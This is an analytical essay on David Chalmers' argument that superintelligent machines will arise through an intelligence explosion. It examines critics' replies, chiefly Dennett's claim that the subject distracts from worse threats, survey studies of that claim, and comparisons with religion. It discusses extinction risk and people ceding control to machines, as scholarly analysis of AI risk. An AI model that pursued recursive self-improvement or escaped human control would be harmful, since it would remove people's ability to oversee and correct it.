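# Dismissals of the singularity argument: distraction, faith and the limits of machines

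## Chalmers' argument and what would count as answering it

The singularity, or intelligence explosion, is a hypothetical rapid rise to far-greater-than-human intelligence as each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for decades people discussed it mainly on internet forums and in popular books and science fiction. In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, turned it into an argument with numbered premises that other philosophers could dispute. He concluded that machines far more intelligent than any human will exist within centuries, unless something stops the people or machines that could build them.

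More than two dozen commentaries followed. Some critics attacked a premise, but some of the best-known attacked the subject itself. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought it a distraction from a worse threat. Selmer Bringsjord and coauthors, in a chapter of a separate book, accused believers in the singularity of fideism, the view that one ought to believe a momentous claim despite little or no evidence. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield offered what she called a reality check. Whether these criticisms bear on Chalmers' argument depends on exactly what he argued.

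### Good's reasoning

The core of Chalmers' argument comes from "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Chalmers stopped his quotation there, but Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote the full sentence in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. It adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

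Good's short passage has two gaps. It starts with an ultraintelligent machine that already exists and gives no reason to expect one. It also infers what would happen from what the machine could do, but a machine that can design a better one may lack the materials to build it, or may prefer not to. Chalmers' version addresses both gaps by adding premises about how such a machine would come to exist and an explicit exception for capacities that nobody uses.

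The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word "singularity" later, in 1983, and writers have used it for anything from unpredictably fast technological change to a moment when speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers uses it to mean Good's feedback loop, whether or not anything goes to infinity. He expected the laws of physics to rule out infinite speed and intelligence, so ridiculing infinite intelligence doesn't answer his argument.

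### The premises and their qualifiers

Three labels carry the argument. AI is artificial intelligence of human level or greater, which means at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument of Chalmers then runs:

1. First premise: there will be AI, before long, absent defeaters.
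2. Second premise: if there is AI, then AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Third premise: if there is AI+, then AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Conclusion: there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers' argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. How hard that is depends a good deal on the qualifiers.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of the three intervals, so still roughly centuries. Other advocates had been much bolder. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers chose the longer span to make the prediction conservative while keeping it close enough to be interesting. Because the span is so long, the failings of AI systems at any given date do little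 to weaken the first premise. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that existing AI showed human-level AI to be far off. In a 2012 reply to his critics, which has the same main title as the article, *The Singularity*, Chalmers answered that this might count against predictions of AI within years, perhaps within decades, but hardly within centuries.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational, because people or the machines themselves might not want to build successors, or might forbid it. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely obstacle to a singularity. He did not let the term cover everything that could prevent one, because the argument's conclusion would then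 be close to a tautology. For example, if human intelligence is already near the highest possible level, a premise of the argument is false, but this does not count as a defeater.

The exception covers many pessimistic predictions. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that humans may destroy themselves through disease, environmental damage or weapons before any singularity arrives, and Chalmers could accept this without changing his conclusion. But Chalmers conceded that a shortage of resources might count either as a circumstance that blocks a capacity, which the exception covers, or as a sign that the capacity never existed. In the second case, an objection about energy or money becomes an objection to a premise.

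### What supports each premise

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first relies on whole brain emulation, which means simulating a brain on a computer in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. The brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it before long, and the emulation would be AI. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so humans, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. By 2012 Chalmers had given the evolutionary argument a secondary role. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pressed the worry that intelligence may have evolved only through extraordinary luck. Any creature able to ask how likely intelligence was to evolve would find that luck in its own past, however rare it was.

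Two of Chalmers' stipulations limit what can count against this premise. First, he measures intelligence only by behaviour and dispositions to behave, because systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whatever went on inside them. A critic who holds that a machine would lack consciousness or real understanding has therefore not yet denied that there will be AI in his sense. Second, he allows an AI to be something other than a computer program. If human thought uses some physical process that no algorithm can capture, engineers might build a device that uses the same process.

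The second premise rests on the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Programs and learning algorithms are extendible, since almost every one so far has had a better successor. Biological reproduction, the current standard way of making human-level intelligence, is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent babies.

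Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, because past a certain point, copying a brain more faithfully does not make the copy more intelligent. Chalmers acknowledged this, but answered that emulations would speed up the search for another, extendible method, because engineers could run them on faster hardware, link them in large groups, modify them and learn from them. This is plausible, but it means that the argument he came to rely on most for the first premise does not lead directly to the second.

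The third premise turns Good's reasoning into an induction. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount. If it can build a system that exceeds it by at least as much, and that system can do the same, and so on, then after enough steps there will be AI++. The induction depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

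Chalmers' argument depends on how quickly the gains from each generation shrink. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold. If the gains instead halve each time, as Chalmers imagined, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many generations follow. He called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles. He replied that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. He also pointed out that the proportionality thesis needs to hold for only one type of system, over enough generations to reach AI++.

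At two years per generation, those 49 steps take 98 years, which is long for "within decades". Chalmers therefore added the assumption that AI+ systems would run on much faster hardware than brains do. If each generation also works twice as fast as the one before, the steps take two years, one year, six months and so on, and all 49 take less than four years.

Ord (2026) isolates this variable in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He notes that AI already helps with parts of its own development, such as writing code and running experiments, and asks what kinds of growth this feedback loop could produce. He lets the growth rate of capability *A* be a function *f*(*A*) and adds up the time needed for each small gain, which gives the integral of 1/*f*(*A*). If *f* is *A* raised to a power greater than one, the integral is finite, so the curve has a vertical asymptote. If *f* is *A* log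 *A*, growth still outruns every exponential, but the integral diverges and there is no asymptote. Ord's main result is that an asymptote requires the generation time, the time to go once around the loop, to shrink rapidly towards zero. Chalmers does not need an asymptote, because AI++ is a finite level. He does need the generations to be quick, or at least few, and the proportionality thesis does not establish that empirical claim.

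Some critics doubt that "intelligence" names one measurable thing. Chalmers offered a second version of the argument that does not need a general notion of intelligence. It starts with a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, since better programmers can create better programmers still. It then assumes that a capacity people care about, such as scientific reasoning, rises with the first. The explosion follows from these assumptions. The weak point is the assumed correlation, because machines might become excellent programmers and remain mediocre at everything else. Chalmers regarded that as an open question.

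### Why he wrote it this way

Good was an eminent academic, yet his article went largely unappreciated, and later discussion took place mostly outside universities. Chalmers noted some exceptions. Douglas Hofstadter had organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana in 1999 and Stanford in 2000, and Bostrom's institute at Oxford had held related events. Chalmers guessed that the idea's "highly speculative flavour" had put other academics off, but he gave no evidence for this beyond the neglect itself. His guess does fit the reception of one of his own early talks. An account on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) called his performance abysmal and "precisely the sort of thing that gives philosophy a bad name".

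Chalmers numbered his premises because, once a speculative claim has the form of an argument, one can see "just what opponents need to deny" and work out what follows from denying it. He asked opponents to say where they thought the case fails. They might point to a structural obstacle, meaning that no capacity amplifies itself for long enough; to a correlation obstacle, meaning that the capacity that grows explosively is not one that matters; or to a particular defeater. Believers, in turn, have to argue that no such obstacle exists. Chalmers claimed only a prima facie case, with no knockdown arguments.

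### The 2012 symposium and its score

Awret (2012) recalls in *Introduction* that the plan for a symposium took shape at a party after the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, where Chalmers had lectured on the singularity. Awret became guest editor, and the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the commentaries in two special issues. The first contained thirteen, including those by Dennett and Greenfield, according to the contents list from the journal's publisher, Imprint Academic. Bringsjord's contribution, in the second issue, is a different paper from the fideism chapter and argues from the theory of computation.

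In his reply Chalmers sorted the 26 contributions by attitude. About four wholeheartedly endorsed the view that a singularity is likely, and another eleven or so leaned that way or discussed the possibility sympathetically. Three were mildly sceptical, including Dennett's, and about seven were thoroughly sceptical, including Greenfield's and Bringsjord's. He did not classify the remaining paper, by Richard Brown, on consciousness and simulated worlds. The proportions are weak evidence of what academics at large believed, since most of these authors had accepted an invitation to write about the subject.

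Chalmers then called his goal in putting the argument into premise form "partially successful". He judged that three of the seven thorough sceptics had engaged with his arguments in detail: Bringsjord, the AI researcher Drew McDermott and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky. The other four, Aleksander, Greenfield, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn, had in his view expressed scepticism without really engaging with them.

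This is Chalmers' own count, and Awret, the guest editor, describes the same papers differently. According to Awret, Greenfield argues against two steps of the emulation argument, that the brain is a machine and that people will be able to emulate it, and Heylighen seems to reject both as well. Awret describes Aleksander as holding that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the capacity to design. That is an objection to the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers was mildly disappointed to find no commentator focusing on. So Chalmers counted four commentators as not engaging with his argument, but Awret connects three of them with the support for a particular premise. Chalmers may still be right that they did not argue the point closely. But by "engaging" he evidently meant more than contradicting something he had said, and he never explained how much more.

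### Telling an answer from a dismissal

A clearer standard is that a critic engages a premise by identifying it, or the support for it, and giving a reason against it as Chalmers stated it. Chalmers allows centuries, measures intelligence by behaviour and makes an exception for defeaters, so the reason must apply on those terms. It can still be a poor reason, and the critic need not use Chalmers' labels or work through his steps in order. A neuroscientist who explains why nobody could ever simulate a brain is addressing the emulation argument, whether or not she says so.

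McDermott's commentary shows why an objection should be checked against the exact premise it targets. He objected that the argument for the third premise is unsound, because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, approaches a limit. Such a series does approach a limit, but Chalmers pointed out that he had defined the steps so that every generation exceeds its creator by at least a fixed amount, which rules out shrinking steps. McDermott's formal point therefore fails against the premise as stated, though he can still deny that every generation will manage the fixed amount. To support that denial he would have to argue against the proportionality thesis itself, and Chalmers complained that he had not addressed the original article's defence of it. The fullest attempt to argue against the thesis is the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*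 (2024). Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts the assumption of sustained growth. He objects that Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with a single data point, the comparison between Turing and an average human.

Some replies to Chalmers name no premise of his argument that there will be AI++, and it would be unfair to fault them for that, because they dispute a different claim. Chalmers also argued that an intelligence explosion might end disease and poverty, or end the human race, so even a small chance of one makes it worth thinking about now. A critic could grant that AI++ will probably arrive within three centuries and still hold that nobody alive today can do anything useful about it, or that the same thinkers would do more good working on something else. Dennett's complaint about distraction is of this kind,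 and its merit depends on whether attention to the singularity draws effort away from more serious problems. Even if it does, that is no reason to think AI++ is less likely.

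## Dennett's claim that the subject distracts from a worse threat

Dennett (2012) gave the singularity only a small part of the ten pages of *The Mystery of David Chalmers*, which is mainly about Chalmers' views on consciousness. He praised Chalmers' article for its clear style and fair treatment of the issues, but said its first thirty-odd pages had not changed his mind about the topic and had only led him to conclude that "thinking about the Singularity is a singularly imprudent pastime". He allowed that people who think about it look prudent, but said they turn their attention away from a much more serious threat that has already arrived and "shows no sign of being an idle fantasy". That threat was the internet, to which he thought people were becoming slaves, if they were not already.

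### His objection about measuring intelligence

Dennett made one brief objection to the argument itself. As Chalmers reports it, Dennett held that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so anthropocentric that it distorts what it is meant to measure. The worry has some force, because all three premises rank systems by intelligence. Calling a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human assumes a scale that includes both, and the definition of AI++ assumes that the scale also includes a mouse.

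Chalmers replied that an anthropocentric measure would at least capture something humans care about, so a machine that far exceeded people on it would still matter enormously. He added that the argument may work just as well with a less anthropocentric measure that humans did not devise. He concluded that Dennett had given no reason to deny any of the argument's premises.

The answer about what humans care about is the better one. If machines far exceed people at science, there will be little comfort in learning that the measure of intelligence was parochial. But this answer assumes that the premises stay true when "intelligence" has the parochial meaning. That is doubtful for the third premise, which rests on the proportionality thesis. Human tests spread out the differences between people, and a step of the same size far above the human range might correspond to no particular gain in design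 ability, or to nothing at all.

So Dennett's point could be developed into an objection to the proportionality thesis. Nothing in Chalmers' account suggests that Dennett took it that far, and most of the objection would not apply to the version of the singularity argument that starts from a single self-amplifying capacity, such as programming.

### The steps of the distraction argument

The remark about the internet is an example of a distraction argument, which tells people to drop a topic because it draws attention from more serious problems. Dennett put his in one sentence, so a reader has to fill in the steps:

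1. People have a limited amount of attention.
2. Thinking about the singularity uses attention that would otherwise go to our dependence on the internet.
3. Our dependence on the internet is a more serious threat than the singularity.
4. So people should stop thinking about the singularity.

Few people would dispute step 1. Step 2 is an empirical claim about what people would do if they gave up the subject, and it is easy to doubt. A philosopher who stops thinking about the singularity may well go back to thinking about consciousness, as Dennett did a few lines later. Step 3 compares two threats, and the comparison depends on how likely each is. Dennett's phrase about idle fantasies suggests that he thought a singularity very unlikely, but he gave no argument for that.

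Even if all three steps are true, the conclusion does not follow. McDermott (2012), in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, made a similar complaint. By Chalmers's account, McDermott thought it more important to talk about environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war. Chalmers answered Dennett and McDermott together, writing that the potential fallacy hardly needed pointing out. A topic may be important even if another is more important, and the world has plenty of people to think about both.

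The reply does not fully answer Dennett, who claimed not just that one subject matters more but that the other takes attention from it. But it does show that his argument leaves out how much good a person would do by switching, which depends on how many people are already working on the more serious problem. Chalmers observed that thousands of people were already thinking about the internet and millions about the environment. Suppose a hundred people gave up the singularity. They would add 2 per cent to a group of 5,000 working on the internet, but only 0.002 per cent to a group of 5 million working on the environment. If each extra per cent of effort removes the same share of a problem, McDermott's environmental threat would have to be a thousand times as serious as Dennett's internet threat for the switch to do as much good.

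The threat McDermott chose, nuclear war, is one of Chalmers' defeaters, so if McDermott is right about where the world is heading, a singularity is less likely. That is a reason to spend less time on the subject, though not to reject Chalmers' conclusion.

### What a 1 per cent chance would justify

Chalmers wrote that if there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century, it is pretty clearly a good idea for at least a hundred people to be thinking hard about the possibility now. The 1 per cent is the chance that a singularity actually happens, so it already allows for wars and anything else that might prevent one.

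He did not show how he got from the percentage to the hundred people, a step that also depends on how much their work would reduce the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that one singularity in ten would kill everyone if nobody had prepared for it. The chance of extinction is then 0.1 per cent over the century, which for eight billion people means an expected eight million deaths. A hundred people working throughout the century put in 10,000 years of work. If they reduced the risk by a hundredth of its size, they would save an expected 80,000 lives, or eight for each year of work, which few careers can match. If they reduced it by a millionth, they would save an expected eight lives in total, and almost any useful job would be a better choice.

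The answer therefore depends at least as much on whether thinking in advance helps as on the 1 per cent figure. A critic could accept the figure and still say that nobody can prepare for machines whose design nobody can foresee. Chalmers anticipated this objection. He admitted that the thinking might make no significant difference, but said people cannot reasonably judge that without doing a good bit of thinking first. This is a strong reason to have some people work on the subject, but a weak reason to have a great many do so. This reason would no longer hold if the first hundred people worked for a few decades and found nothing useful to do.

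In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) defends the general principle behind Chalmers' figure, that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to critics of talk about AI catastrophe, above all a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about doomsday when AI poses risks today. Price took the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly one per ten million flights, as a very crude upper bound on an acceptable risk to the whole species. If only one singularity in a thousand would end in extinction, a 1 per cent chance of a singularity would carry an extinction risk of one in 100,000, a hundred times Price's bound. The comparison is rough, since it sets the risk over a century against the risk of a single flight, but the margin is wide.

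One objection to this style of reasoning is that it lets any sufficiently frightening story dominate, however improbable. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price answered that the probabilities people actually give for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. If that is right, someone who wants to set the subject aside has to argue that the chance is extremely small, and Dennett did not. Price's principle is less useful against McDermott, because nuclear war would also be a very large disaster.

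The distraction argument still succeeds when attention to the singularity reduces attention to the worse problem and the person who switches would do more good there. The second condition is hard to meet for the first hundred people working on a neglected subject, but it may be easy to meet for the ten-thousandth.

### Dennett after 2012

Dennett continued to worry about the internet, and Tufts University's *Publications* page lists a 2014 piece by him called "Living without the internet for a couple of weeks". In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), he repeated the distraction argument but named a different threat. He acknowledged the argument that it is prudent to start preparing whether the singularity is ten, a hundred or a thousand years away. He replied that such alarm calls distract people from the more pressing problem that they are about to hand control of civilisation to "artificial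 agents that can't think".

Dennett thought the real danger was "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". He argued that each step towards this makes sense when people take it. It would be foolish to do large sums on paper when a calculator is faster and almost never wrong, and a phone navigates better than its owner. If a system such as IBM's Watson came to diagnose illness better than human experts, doctors would be morally obliged to use its results, and a doctor who overruled it would invite a malpractice suit. Dennett warned that people credit machines with more understanding than they have, and so trust the results when they shouldn't. People also lose skills they stop using, so they would be helpless if the machines shut down. He thought that a crash of the internet could lead people to destroy society within days.

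This improves on the 2012 remark because Dennett now explains what the harm is and how it would come about. But it makes the claim of distraction harder to believe. Anyone studying how people could keep control of very capable machines will also have to ask how much authority to give less capable ones. The internet and the singularity were separate subjects, but these two questions overlap, and work on one may well help with the other.

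In March 2019 Dennett and Chalmers debated the question in front of more than 1,200 people in Brooklyn. In the transcript in Brockman's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (2019), Dennett opens by saying he disagreed with almost nothing Chalmers had said. He accepted that conscious AI is possible in principle, but compared it to a bridge across the Atlantic, which nobody will build because it would be foolish and cost too much. He said of conscious AI that "we're not going to see it", partly because the world already has plenty of conscious agents and the artificial ones would not be as good. He wanted "smart tools" instead of artificial colleagues. He feared that long before superintelligence arrived, people would depend so heavily on lesser systems that they would become fragile.

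In Chalmers' terms, a decision that the thing is not worth building is a motivational defeater, so this prediction is compatible with his conclusion. Chalmers did not dispute that it would be good to stick to tools, but he doubted that people would. He gave the example of Tesla's cars, which at first showed drivers a route and now had a button that let the car follow it. He expected much stronger pressure to hand over control in finance and war, where a human in the loop would be too slow. Dennett replied that if Chalmers was right about this, "we're in for a very bad future indeed".

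Dennett also thought that people who expected such systems soon were wrong. He said that turning Watson into an autonomous agent would take many person-centuries of work, and that nobody yet knew how to do it. Like Aleksander's objection, the labour estimate does little to show that such systems won't arrive within centuries, since a thousand engineers do ten person-centuries of work every year. The lack of a known method is a stronger objection, but he did not argue that nobody would find one.

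In 2012 Dennett had complained that the singularity was taking people's attention, but by 2023 he feared that machines would be used to control it. In *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023), which *The Atlantic* published online on 16 May, he warned that creating counterfeit digital people could destroy civilisation. Democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, he argued, and convincing fakes would let the most powerful people, companies and governments control citizens' attention and, through it, the citizens. In *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023), the philosopher Eric Schliesser called the essay alarmist and found it notable that Dennett was scathing about companies such as Google and OpenAI and about the AI community, which included many of his admirers.

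In the same month, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* called on the world to prioritise reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Dennett and Chalmers both signed it. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the organisers verified signatories by email or personal contact.

Dennett's signature does not show that he had come to accept the singularity argument. The one-sentence statement mentions neither superintelligence nor an intelligence explosion, and a person could sign it for fear that clueless machines will be given too much authority or that people will misuse them. The signature is harder to reconcile with the view that talk of AI catastrophe is an imprudent distraction, because the statement puts extinction from AI next to nuclear war, McDermott's preferred subject, and its signatories called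 for the world to attend to both.

### Does the subject take attention from other problems?

After 2023 the distraction argument became a common reply to warnings about AI. Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the politician turned Meta executive Nick Clegg said that talk of extinction drew attention from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Thorstad, who has also argued against the proportionality thesis, made a similar case in a blog post. These critics were addressing a wider set of worries than Dennett was in 2012, because a singularity is only one way in which AI might cause a catastrophe. But like him they assumed that concern about one threat draws attention from others, and this time researchers tested that assumption.

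Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style uniform, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

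Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of each within ten years, and its impact if it happened. If the distraction hypothesis is true, people who have just read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower. The table gives the estimated effect of the extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms. The last column gives the P-value, corrected for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually count a result as statistically significant if this value is below 0.05.

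| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

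Six of the seven estimates are positive, including the only one that is statistically significant. The exception in the table, a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, fits the distraction claim, but it narrowly misses significance and did not recur in the third experiment, which had more participants. As expected, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the third experiment, all the groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

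Hoes and Gilardi's experiment is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about bias or job losses, at least for a few minutes. It is weaker evidence about attention in Dennett's sense, because people can care more about one problem without caring less about another, but they have limited time to spend on them. The experiment also gave one group five headlines about extinction without accounting for the five others they would replace in a newspaper. Hoes and Gilardi did not track what participants read, gave money to or worked on afterwards.

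In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further, citing the study as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true", which a survey of opinions cannot establish.

The public may be hard to distract with this subject. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about harms close to home, such as losing a job or damage to relationships and mental health, raised concern about AI. They report that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. If so, such campaigns have probably not drawn many activists away from other causes. A critic could also take this result as a reason to talk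 about other subjects instead.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), most of them philosophers, reconstructed the version of the distraction argument common in the media with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to aim their laws at future AI. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of AI today.

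For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to 25.2 billion dollars, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the fear. Executives do have great influence over policy, but so did tobacco and energy executives, who usually played risks down. As for politicians, the governor of California signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues judged the distraction claims "largely unsupported". One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development, so the group is not wholly neutral, though anyone can check their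 reasoning.

Part of their evidence supports less than they conclude from it. They point out that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased, but attention to present harms could have grown and still be smaller than it would have been without that talk. They rightly refused to blame talk of extinction for the rise in investment merely because the two rose together, and the same caution applies here.

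They also conceded that talk of existential risk could lead to some distraction, in principle and in practice, because there may be real trade-offs between kinds of risk. Someone worried about bias may want to put effort into cleaning the data that AI systems learn from, while someone worried about extinction may regard that work as ineffective. A regulator with a fixed budget would have to choose between the two concerns. Dennett, however, was writing for readers of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, few of whom would otherwise have spent the time on the internet problem.

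## Explaining the belief by its origins

After his remark about the internet, Dennett spent the rest of his commentary on consciousness. He read Chalmers' article as "a mystery story of sorts", in which the mystery is why Chalmers argues that a machine could be conscious but rejects the materialism that Dennett thought followed from this. According to Awret, Dennett held that Chalmers' own work shows his view of consciousness to be unfounded, and then speculated about why Chalmers holds it anyway. Dennett offered seven explanations, including faith, fame and Freud.

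These explanations are genetic arguments, which people use to judge a belief by how others came to hold it. Dennett's was about a belief concerning consciousness, but other critics have explained belief in the singularity in the same way, usually by comparing it with religion. Such explanations are easy to invent but hard to check. Some may be true, but what would follow from that needs to be stated carefully.

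### Dennett's puzzle about consciousness

Chalmers believes that consciousness involves a further fact, because someone could know everything about the physical structure of a system and still not know what its experiences are like. He illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which Mary, a neuroscientist in a black-and-white room, knows all about the physical processes involved in seeing colour but doesn't know what it is like to see red.

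Chalmers sorts philosophers by their response to such cases. Type-A materialists, such as Dennett, deny that there is any gap in knowledge and think that someone who knew all the physical facts would have nothing more to learn. Type-B materialists, such as Ned Block, accept the gap but hold that consciousness is still physical. Chalmers, a property dualist, accepts the gap and thinks that consciousness involves properties beyond the physical ones.

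Chalmers is also a functionalist about consciousness, meaning he thinks that whether a system is conscious depends on how its parts are organised, not on whether they are neurons or silicon. He defended this view with a thought experiment in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person behaves as before and keeps saying that nothing has changed. If the finished silicon brain is unconscious, then consciousness either vanished when the surgeons replaced one tiny part or faded gradually. Chalmers thinks it extremely unlikely that one neuron could make so much difference. If consciousness faded, the person might at some point experience only black and white while sincerely insisting that the colours were as bright as ever. He finds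 that hard to believe too, so he concludes that consciousness would remain throughout.

Dennett liked this argument and wondered why it had not turned Chalmers into a type-A materialist. Chalmers answered that faded experience would be strange but not logically impossible, and that even if it were impossible, the argument would show only that a brain and its silicon copy are alike with respect to consciousness. Mary could work out from the physical facts what the copy experiences only if she could do the same for the brain, and vice versa.

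The second answer blocks Dennett's inference, because showing that two things are alike does not establish what either is like. The first answer leaves the old dispute between Dennett and Chalmers unresolved. Dennett thought that nobody should take mere logical possibilities seriously. Chalmers uses them to distinguish the two kinds of materialist. He holds that there is a gap if it is even logically possible for a being to be physically identical to a person but have no experience.

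### What the diagnoses could show

Dennett also quoted Chalmers as saying that it was pointless to present him with counterarguments, since none could shake his intuition. Chalmers replied that Dennett had misquoted him. He said he very much liked counterarguments, but that they had to avoid presupposing their conclusion, and Dennett's did not. Looking for causes of Chalmers's belief other than his arguments is natural if he has said that no argument will move him, but premature if he has asked for better ones.

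Chalmers called the diagnoses hopeless, because many people to whom they could not apply share his reasons for believing in the gap. He named Ray Kurzweil and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who both look like thorough reductionists. Kurzweil is an odd choice, since he is a chief example for critics who explain belief in the singularity by religion. Pinker is a better choice, but a remark in a footnote to the 2010 article, that most materialists in philosophy are type-B, is stronger evidence. If that is right, most of Dennett's allies accept the gap, and it would be strange if they all did so because of fame.

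This means that finding a disreputable cause for one person's belief would do little to discredit the belief itself. Dennett could still be right about Chalmers, because two people can hold the same belief for different reasons. Chalmers allowed that a deep analysis might uncover some subtle illusion to which huge numbers of intelligent people are prone. He said Dennett had tried to give such an analysis in his more serious moments, and he wished Dennett would do so again, for both consciousness and the singularity.

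Even if all seven diagnoses were correct, the singularity argument would not be affected. Chalmers said that his views about consciousness play only a marginal role in the article, and its three premises concern intelligence as measured by behaviour, so they could all be true even if no machine were ever conscious. Consciousness matters later in the article, where Chalmers asks whether a person would survive uploading, the transfer of their mind from a brain to a computer.

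Chalmers had also tried to head off the puzzle in a 2010 footnote. He separated the question of whether the physical basis of consciousness is biological or functional from the question of whether consciousness is identical to that basis or distinct from it. A dualist, who thinks they are distinct, can still believe that silicon could support consciousness, and Chalmers could not see why a dualist should favour creatures with human biology. According to Chalmers, Dennett said nothing about this distinction.

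Chalmers' dualism, if it distorted his article at all, should have made him more sceptical of the singularity. People might never be able to emulate a brain if nonphysical processes help to drive human behaviour. Chalmers raised this possibility as an objection to his own first premise and replied that there is not much evidence for it.

### The comparison with religion

Critics have also proposed reasons why people believe in the singularity. In 2009 the blog Rationally Speaking described Chalmers as someone who "reads too much science fiction" and cannot recover his disbelief when he returns to the real world. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, gave a far more careful account of where such ideas come from.

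Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, applied the label "Apocalyptic AI" to popular science books that promise immortality through uploading and the resurrection of the dead as software copies. The main ones are by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by Kurzweil. Geraci compared them with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. The first two columns below give his comparison, and the third adds Chalmers' premises and conclusion.

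| | Ancient apocalyptic texts | Moravec and Kurzweil | Chalmers' argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil forces make good people suffer | Bodies make people slow to learn, quick to forget and mortal | It assumes nothing about this |
| What will happen | God will soon defeat evil | Technology will very soon free minds from bodies | AI++ will exist within centuries |
| How certain it is | God has planned it | Progress makes it inevitable | It will happen absent defeaters |
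| What people become | Angelic beings in a kingdom without evil | Immortal software in a virtual paradise | It does not say |

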